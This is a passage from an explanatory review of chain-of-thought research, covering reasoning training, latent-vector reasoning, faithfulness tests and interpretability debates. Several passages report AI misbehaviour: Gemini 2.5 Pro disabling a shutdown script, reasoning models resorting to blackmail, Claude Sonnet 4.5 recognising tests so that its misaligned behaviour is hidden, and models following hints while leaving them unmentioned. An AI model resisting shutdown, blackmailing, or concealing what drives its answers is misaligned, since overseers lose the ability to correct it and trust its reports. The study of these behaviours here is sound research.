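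Dutta and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs, which is a serious gap for tasks that depend on recall or arithmetic. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes other work that found late-layer neurons whose activity corresponds to the current state of a problem and changes with each written step. It concludes that models combine step-by-step work with parallel shortcuts.

### What reasoning training adds

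Llama 2 7B wrote out its steps because the prompt showed it how. Reasoning models do so because of further training, which might give them new abilities or teach them to use the ones they have. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested which in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to make base models behave like the reasoning models trained from them.

They compared nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models had learned through reinforcement learning alone. Four others had learned by distillation, which here means imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The ninth had learned from demonstrations first and then through reinforcement learning. For each pair, the researchers took three steps:

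1. They recorded the reasoning model's activations for each sentence it wrote and sorted them automatically into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.
3. They ran both models on the same text. Where the two predicted the same next token, they kept it. Where they differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and the base model wrote the token.

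The table shows results for two reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. MATH500 has competition-style problems and is harder than GSM8K.

| Reasoning model's training | Test | Base model (%) | Base model with vectors (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
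| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

On average, the vectors closed about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 percent for distilled ones. In the reinforcement learning pairs, Venhoff and colleagues added a vector at only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. When they chose the kind of step at random in two of these pairs, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also changes the reasoning itself.

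The base model did not achieve this alone, because the reasoning model ran alongside it and supplied the timing. The vectors also closed less of the gap on hard problems, with only 49 to 60 percent closed on the two harder test sets for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models may partly reflect a failure to find good vectors. For the model with both kinds of training, the vectors closed about 20 percent of the gap, similar to the result for distilled models, so the main conclusion may not hold for models that learn from demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

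Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast in attention heads. They traced which heads mattered in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at intervals during training. Training on written solutions activated many new heads, most of which stayed active. Reinforcement learning activated only a few, and these switched on and off as the reward rose and fell.

The role of the new heads is less clear. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, disabling five to ten of them lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling such heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so the first change amounts to one problem and the second to four. Park and colleagues identified the heads by comparing how the models begin their replies, for example "Okay, so I have this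 problem", so some of the heads may contribute more to the style of a reasoning model than to its mathematics.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. Training changed which features dominated in the middle layers, but neither added nor removed information about the concepts under study. The measurements stop at the last token of the prompt, so they would miss any mechanism that forms while the model writes its reasoning.

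All three studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly reorganises what a model can already do. None tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and developers of the strongest 2026 models may use far more reinforcement learning.

### Steps kept as vectors

A model has to compress a step into tokens to write it out. Some experimental models, called latent reasoning or latent chain-of-thought models, skip this conversion by feeding the last layer's vector back into the first layer. As with written steps, each result passes through all the layers again, but people can't read the vectors as they would text.

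Two designs dominate the research. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces those steps one by one with vectors during training. CODI trains the same network in two modes, writing out the steps and using vectors, and pushes the two modes towards the same internal state just before the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that the usual training signal applies only to the visible text, so it does not directly specify what any vector should contain.

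Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained or obtained versions of GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, that used six vectors per problem. They compared them with versions that answered immediately or wrote out their steps:

| Method | Arithmetic word problems (%) | Logic puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8 | 76.0 |
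| Written steps | 41.6 | 74.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 98.0 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 81.6 |

The models hardly used the vectors on the logic puzzles, although they scored much higher with them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe shortened the latent stage, or removed its vectors entirely, the answers almost never changed. They also trained single models that could answer in any of the three ways, so that the training was identical for each. On the puzzles, these models did almost no better with vectors than when answering at once. The higher scores therefore came from what the models learned in training rather than from the extra computation.

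On arithmetic, the models did need the vectors, and the expected steps were often readable in them. In one problem, the model must work out how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's vectors and found 30, 40 and 70 in that order.

To test this on a large scale, they took the ten most likely tokens for each vector and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution. Depending on the model, the search found such a solution for 65 to 93 percent of the problems answered correctly and 24 to 36 percent of those answered incorrectly. Solutions taken from other problems matched only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so the matches were not just chance. The search could also use numbers from the question. When these were excluded,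 the rate for correctly answered problems fell to between 8 and 17 percent in three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could verify a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67 percent if it had to pass all three.

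Longer chains gave a different result. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task adapted from Cabannes and colleagues. At each step, the model multiplies the current state by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Given the inputs 4, 9 and 6, it should get 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, then 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves a remainder of 23.

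On problems with two or three steps, Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result from the vectors. Activation patching showed that the model used these results. The researchers changed the second input of a two-step problem, then restored one activation from the original run. The correct answer returned in about 80 percent of cases when they restored the first vector, about 70 percent when they restored the second, and none when they restored a later one. The last input bypassed the vectors and went directly to the position where the model answers.

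For problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Allowing up to 20 vectors for problems with 31 steps did not change this. The model had found a partial shortcut, which is possible because the arithmetic is done modulo 50. If an input is 10, for example, the states 3, 8 and 13 all become 31, so the steps before it no longer matter much. About 59 percent of the possible inputs erase some information about earlier steps in this way, and the answer often depends mainly on the last few inputs.

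When the divisor is a prime number such as 41, different states always stay different and the whole history matters. Liang and Pan compared the methods on problems of up to 31 steps:

| Divisor | Immediate answer (%) | CODI (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 100 |
| 50 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 100 |
| 41 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 100 |

With 41, the intermediate results also disappeared from the vectors. Feeding vectors back gives a model the extra depth in principle, but here the model did not learn during training to use that depth for a long calculation.

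According to both studies, vectors can hold the expected steps in short calculations. But finding a step in a vector does not show that feeding vectors back produced it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) included a control model that used learned, fixed extra tokens in place of the fed-back vectors, so no result could return from the last layer to the first. Correct intermediate results could be read with the logit lens even more often in this model than in CODI.

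Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors or extra tokens and measured how well GPT-2 versions of the models solved arithmetic problems:

| Model | With vectors or extra tokens (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed extra tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Ordinary Coconut depended heavily on its vectors, while the version with mixed training stages did better without them. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on one step at a time and found that a model can also depend on some vectors much more than on others.

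These models are small, and both Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the same decoding methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less pressure to follow human language.

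## Whether the written steps carry the computation

A model that writes a correct chain of thought and then a correct answer might have found the answer without writing the steps. To show that the computation has moved into the text, researchers have to alter or remove the text. Removing the vectors from a latent reasoning model similarly shows whether its answer depends on them.

### Influence, necessity and faithfulness

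*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes for how a model can answer a question after writing out a step. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step. In skip-step reasoning, it depends only on the question. For example, suppose a model writes that Tesla died at 86 and then answers "radon", the element with atomic number 86. If the written age were changed to 76, a model using stepwise reasoning would answer "osmium", which is element 76, while a model using skip-step reasoning would still answer "radon".

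A written step carries the computation if it meets two conditions:

- Influence: changing or removing the step changes the answer.
- Necessity: the model cannot reach the answer without writing the step.

A written step can influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it to solve the problem. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), two versions of a model from different stages of training solved 99 and 98 percent of the test problems without writing out any reasoning. On ten problems that both could solve this way, the earlier version's written reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. When the model was given that reasoning to continue from, it repeated the wrong answer all ten times.

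A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the real causes of the answer, whether or not the model needed to write it. A model might need to write down 86 but leave out that a remark in the prompt made it choose radon over another option, which makes the chain necessary but unfaithful. Another model might find both 86 and radon internally and then write a faithful account of how it did so, even though the text contributed nothing to the answer.

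*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where a model makes an error in a written step but still reaches the right answer, without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

Many later experiments build on Anthropic's tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. In the first test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

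In one question, 30 percent of a population own a TV, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 24 percent of 30 percent is 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67 percent.

The table gives roughly the average share of answers that changed, over all positions of the cut or the mistake:

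| Test | Changed by a cut (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12 | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its written steps most in algebra, where it did badly without them, and hardly at all in school science. The steps also changed many answers on LogiQA but raised accuracy there by only one point, so written steps can influence answers without improving them much.

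Two more tests checked whether the content of the steps mattered. Replacing the steps with rows of dots gave no gain over answering at once, so the extra positions alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the steps left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. Some newer models do benefit from filler tokens such as dots, so researchers need to repeat the dot test for each model.

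Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that, on seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models relied less on the written steps as they got larger and as the problems got easier, so a smaller model can need written steps that a larger one doesn't need for the same sum.

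Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the corruption test, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They took problems that the model had solved in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Across about 21,000 continuations, the share that ended in a wrong answer rose with the difficulty of the test:

| Test | Model's normal accuracy (%) | Wrong answer after a corrupted step (%) |
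|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The low figure for GSM8K does not quite establish Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. In most of those cases the model continued with correct reasoning after the corrupted step, and it may have relied on that new text instead. The experiment shows that the model could recover from one bad step, but not that it could have solved the problems without writing out any steps.

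The kind of corruption seems to matter a great deal, at least for calculations. On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number or operator led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, while misleading statements in words did so at most about 24 percent of the time. The researchers nevertheless attribute nearly all of the variation to task difficulty and almost none to the kind of corruption.

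### Resampling sentences

A sentence inserted by a researcher may be unlike what the model would have written, which can affect the model's response. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by having the model write its own alternatives. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences in length.

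At each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. Among the runs from before, they kept those where the model wrote something with a different meaning in that place. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum is over the possible answers a, where q(a) is the share of runs that end in a when the sentence is present, and p(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. If 80 percent of runs end in the right answer with the original sentence and 40 percent with a replacement, and all other runs end in the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

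Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than those that recalled facts or calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The chance of a correct answer jumped at the thirteenth sentence, where the model began to convert the number to decimal instead. This eventually gave 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. A truncation test that stops the model at that sentence and demands an answer misses the effect, because the model has chosen the right method but not yet done the calculation.

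A calculation can be necessary and still score low, because Bogdan and colleagues measure which sentences determine the course of the reasoning. Once the model is set to convert the number, it will almost always write out the conversion, so resampling any one line of it changes little.

A deleted idea can also come back later in the text. In the follow-up *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. They tested this on a scenario in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

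In the same scenario, replacement text from other sources had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning in 25 to 28 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for replacements the model had written itself in the same context. Text from other sources also had much smaller effects on the final decision. Corruption tests like those of Lanham and of Jia and Mu may therefore understate how much a model relies on its own text.

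### Patching a written step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found an error in the other direction. They left the text unchanged and used activation patching at the steps a model had written while answering multi-hop questions. Each patch replaced one intermediate entity's activation with another's, so they knew in advance which new answer should follow.

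In Qwen3-4B, 76.9 percent of the written steps passed this test at the most responsive layer. Patching random positions produced the expected answer 11.3 percent of the time, and patching the original fact in the prompt did so 83 percent of the time. The written steps therefore had almost as much influence as the original facts. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, only 54.8 percent of steps passed, and the share fell from 68 percent on two-hop questions to 30 percent on six-hop ones.

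Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that editing the text tends to give higher figures than patching, especially on easy questions, possibly because an edit changes what every layer receives, while a patch at one layer leaves other routes to the answer intact. Macar and colleagues found that edits understate influence, but they studied decisions with no single correct answer, so their finding may not apply to chains of facts.

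In controlled arithmetic problems, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found that models worked out the intermediate results while writing the chain of thought rather than before they started. This is consistent with the text serving as working memory, but a model could also compute a result as it writes and then make little use of the written version.

### Rewards for the answer alone

Developers usually train reasoning models with rewards that depend only on the final answer. A model then gains from using its text only if that makes the answer more accurate. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens to the role of the text during such training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and scored each chain of thought by cutting it off after every token k:

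CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score of zero means the model's final answer was as probable at the beginning of the chain as at the end.

Training lowered the score on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and 18 finished below 0.1. Yu and colleagues then trained the model on the same puzzles without reasoning. On puzzles where the chains had scored low on both this measure and a separate model's ability to recover the answer from them, answering directly worked about as well, and on average 5 points better. On the other puzzles, training with reasoning did 18 points better. This comparison is more convincing than the score alone because it directly tests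 whether the model needs the reasoning.

Training the model to imitate good written solutions before reinforcement learning also raised the score on eight puzzles where it had been near zero. With 64 examples, the average score after both stages was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy rose too. The original chains therefore helped little partly because the model had never learned to write useful ones for those puzzles.

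*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning with checkable answers strengthens the causal link between reasoning and answer. Yu and colleagues' results suggest one way to reconcile the two findings. Their scores rose reliably only on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so the effect of training may depend on how much reasoning helps on the task.

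### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers mostly test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and looking for cases where the model switches to B without mentioning the hint. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time.

Later figures vary widely. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open reasoning models with misleading hints and found 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer. In 11.8 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint neither in its reasoning nor in its reply. Some models may have chosen the wrong answer for other reasons, in which case the hint had no influence to disclose. The figures also depend on how responses are classified. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic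 classifier rated 69.7 percent of responses as faithful and another 82.6 percent.

Macar and colleagues tested how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They chose 40 exam questions where a hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the beginning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had worked through many small choices in the text. For example, the model reconsidered less often, with the word "Wait" appearing 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

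These chains were unfaithful because they left out a cause of the answer, but their text still influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not by itself make the reasoning unfaithful. One of its tests replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes.

Models are no more reliable when asked directly how they reached an answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models, and the hints changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models mostly did not mention the hints.

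The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own computation involves addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

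The model gave that explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. The case shows that a model can describe its internal calculation wrongly, but it doesn't show that written steps are useless. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, later passes could have used the 15 and the 1, however the model had found them.

In response to the hint experiments, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing anything about it, because the hint takes no working out, but it may need to write out steps to use a hint that requires a long calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes tasks where a model has to reason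 in text from tasks where it only tends to. The architecture forces some of the reasoning into the text only in the first case, and even then other parts may stay hidden.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models by hiding the hinted answer in a puzzle, such as a multi-digit multiplication or a set of logical constraints. Whether a model needed written steps to decode the hint depended on both the puzzle and the model. Most models could solve the logical puzzles without written steps, but gpt-oss-120b and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model could not. For every model and puzzle type, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 30 percent, even where the model could decode the hint without written steps. Nobody told the models to conceal anything, so these rates measure only their default behavior.

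### Letter counts, products and two-hop questions

For the three tasks, the simplest evidence of necessity is a comparison of accuracy with and without written steps. If a model solves a share p₀ of problems without steps and p₁ with them, at least p₁ − p₀ of the problems are ones that it solves only by writing. As a share of its successes with written steps, this is

share that needed the steps ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

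The results from earlier experiments give these minimum shares:

| Task and model | Without steps (%) | With steps (%) | Successes that needed the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting "a" in 10–20 separated letters, GPT-4o mini | 50.7 | 96.8 | At least 48% |
| Counting "a" in 30–40 separated letters, GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 56.1 | At least 86% |
| Two-hop questions without shortcuts, GPT-4o | 7.6 | 92.8 | At least 92% |

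The two-hop figure is approximate, because the filters against shortcuts may not have left exactly the same questions in both conditions. All three rows describe models from 2024. Since models now do much more without written steps, the shares are probably lower for the best models of 2026.

Qwen3.5-397B solved 99.3 percent of four-digit multiplication problems without written steps, so it needed them for at most 0.7 percent. GLM-4.7 solved only 31.5 percent without them, so the same written steps could be redundant for one model and necessary for the other. GPT-5.5 succeeded at multiplying 9-digit numbers when it was free to write out steps, but there is no score for its immediate answers, so we can only infer that it needed the steps from how hard the problem is.

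A test that underestimates what a model can do without written steps overstates how much the model needs them. Qwen3.5-397B scored zero without written steps when the prompt had no solved examples, and using that score in the formula would wrongly count every success as dependent on writing. Comparing scores with and without written steps also shows only that the model needed to write something. To find out whether it needed a particular line, such as the partial product 3,948,300 in 4,387 × 2,956, researchers have to change that line and prevent the model from writing the correct value again later.

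An error in the written steps can spoil the answer even when a model no longer needs the steps. Qwen3.5-397B can almost always multiply two 4-digit numbers without writing steps, but if it first writes a wrong partial product, it may use that number and get a wrong total. The model in the post-training study did this on all ten of its problems.

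## Whether forward-pass studies have lost their subject

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have examined in detail how models fail to count letters, multiply numbers and combine two facts when they must answer without writing out steps. People who use current chatbots rarely see these failures, because the model writes out its steps or runs a program. This raises the question of whether the research still explains anything that matters.

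### The case against the studies

The argument that it doesn't has four premises:

1. The behaviour worth explaining is what models do in actual use.
2. In actual use, models now succeed at these tasks by writing out steps.
3. Explaining a behaviour means explaining the computation that produces it.
4. An immediate answer comes from a different computation.

If all of these are true, an account of why immediate answers go wrong tells us little about the models people use.

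The choice of models strengthens the argument. Datta and colleagues studied letter counting in models of at most 9 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues challenged hop-by-hop recall using Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, which dates from 2021. Bai and colleagues chose 4-digit multiplication because it was the simplest case that standard training failed to teach. They used a much smaller model, a two-layer network, because it was the smallest that could learn the task when written steps were gradually removed during training. Those choices are sensible for an experiment, but the researchers selected the failure they studied, and their network is very unlike a deployed model.

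The prompts can be just as remote from normal use. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, got every 4-digit product wrong when it had to answer immediately without solved examples. A researcher who traced the circuit behind those failures would have learned how the model reacts to an unfamiliar prompt, but nothing about multiplication.

Studying failures like "strawberry" also takes time that researchers could spend on other questions, such as why a model put a security flaw into important code. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, warns in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can waste many months on questions that lead nowhere.

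### Choosing problems by their use

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering networks almost completely. It has dropped that aim, partly because most existing tools struggle with large models, long chains of thought and agents that act over many steps. The team now advises researchers to start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well and then choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. It recommends studying reasoning models, because standard techniques often break on them and few people have studied them. It leaves toy models and very small language models, such as GPT-2 Small, off its list of useful settings and asks for a more convincing justification for projects that use them.

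This view is milder than the claim that only behaviour in actual use matters. The team cares most about future models, which nobody can study yet, and treats current ones as stand-ins. A two-layer multiplication network could also be a stand-in, but people who defend studying it would have to explain what it stands in for.

Four days later, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied in a personal capacity with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The author expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and therefore wants knowledge that will outlast them. Unless someone understands why a fix works, no one can tell which changes would break it, and it may stop working without warning. The essay compares this understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer at once which assumptions were wrong, while print statements give only a few clues at a time.

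The essay's best evidence is that explanations of model behaviour have become simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which at 64 channels each makes more than 1,500 channels. The OpenAI team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models that are easier to understand, and it has not yet shown that the method works on existing ones. One reader commented on the essay that full understanding is unattainable because no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind.

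Another objection to choosing research problems by their expected use is that important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to continue it, but argues that curiosity already attracts more researchers to such work than its value justifies.

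The argument that basic research sometimes becomes useful later applies to the three failures only if the findings also hold for other models. The results of fine-tuning GPT-4o already cast doubt on Datta and colleagues' claim that miscounting is structural.

### Correct answers that may not need the text

Written steps clearly accounted for most of GPT-4o's success on two-hop questions. Their role is harder to judge in the best models of 2026, because GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B multiply 4-digit numbers almost perfectly without them. When these models write out the steps of a multiplication, a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from those steps. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), Google DeepMind notes that a model probably copies its final answer from its chain of thought, but may also recompute it or recall it from memory.

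Models may therefore do more of the work that users rely on within single forward passes now than in 2024. Users can also switch reasoning off in some models to get faster or cheaper replies, and those models then answer without writing out steps first.

Models now fail less often at multiplying 4-digit numbers without written steps, so there are fewer of those failures to study. But even GPT-6 Astra missed most KenKen puzzles and Hash tasks without written steps. Researchers can still study unaided failures, though on harder problems and in much larger models than the ones they have mostly examined.

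### Explaining a chain of thought by its sentences

Researchers can sometimes explain a behaviour without explaining the computation behind it. Nanda's team did not need to look inside the network to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems in a terminal and had been told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script instead. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it could not reconcile finishing the task with allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

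Bogdan and colleagues propose the sentence as the unit of analysis, arguing that a single forward pass is too fine-grained for a model that reads its own output. Macar and colleagues want researchers to study the whole distribution of chains of thought a model could have written, rather than just one. An immediate answer follows a fixed path through the network, but a reasoning model draws its chain at random from that distribution.

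In one of their experiments, Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and mentions of skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered the chance of an interview too. The name also affected which considerations the model wrote down, which helps explain its biases. A circuit diagram of a single forward pass would be a poor way to find these effects.

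Sentence-level research still examines the network's internals. Two of Bogdan and colleagues' three methods depend on attention. One looks for "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences were mostly about plans, doubts and checks. Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads. The other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence.

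Neither method agrees closely with resampling. The correlation was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, though the latter rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider the blocked-attention result substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) applies a harder test, comparing the blocked-attention scores with a map of how each step in the text builds on earlier ones. For QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems, the scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step builds on the nearest ones. The scores may be too noisy, or the model may not use its text in the way a reader would infer. If the model does not, researchers cannot rely on the text alone.

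Sometimes a model's text and behaviour are both misleading. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda's team uses this case to argue that a very incomplete understanding of a model's internals can be enough. That supports studying internals, but not necessarily seeking a full account of why a single pass fails.

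### Many passes through one network

A model writes a chain of thought through a series of forward passes, and each pass can compute much more than the one token it adds to the text. Some interpretability researchers therefore see studying internal states as unavoidable. Someone who reads only the text will miss whatever the model computes before it begins to write, and whatever it computes along the way but leaves out of the text.

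It is difficult to know which forward passes to study. Google DeepMind describes a model that spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a mathematics problem. It then writes "Wait", finds the mistake when it checks its work, and switches to another method. After 40 more sentences it reaches the correct answer, spends another 15 checking it, and then repeats it. The last pass probably just copies the answer. The hard part may have been doubting the first approach, finding the error or choosing the new method, and a diagram of a single pass won't show which.

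Standard tools also rely on the assumption that influence flows only upwards through the layers, but each written token carries it back to the first layer. The team roughly estimates that a model with 50 layers can do about 100 sequential steps in one pass, and about 100,000 in a chain of 1,000 tokens. Causal tests are difficult too. If researchers edit a sentence and keep the rest of the chain, the model continues from text it would not have written. If they let the model rewrite the rest, the new text may be completely different, which makes the two runs hard to compare.

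Nanda's team still considers the problem tractable and suggests that identifying and studying the key passes may be enough. The three tasks suit this approach because their written solutions are short and the purpose of each line is obvious. In "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon", the passes that recall the age and the element are easy to identify.

But those passes do different work from an immediate answer:

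| Task | What an immediate answer requires | What the written solution requires |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | Adding up the counts for several tokens | Spelling each token, then keeping a tally |
| Multiplication | Combining all the digit products and carries that affect each digit | Shorter products, then a sum |
| Two-hop recall | Looking up a fact about an entity that is not in the text | Recalling one fact at a time |

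Writing out the steps mostly avoids the operation that failed. A model that writes down each partial product doesn't need the scheme of stored digit pairs that Bai and colleagues found. The premise that an immediate answer comes from a different computation is therefore largely right about the failures, but it is wrong about smaller skills such as spelling a token, adding two numbers or recalling a fact, which a model must perform within a few passes whether or not it writes out the rest. Venhoff and colleagues' experiments with base models suggest that reinforcement learning leaves many of these skills in place.

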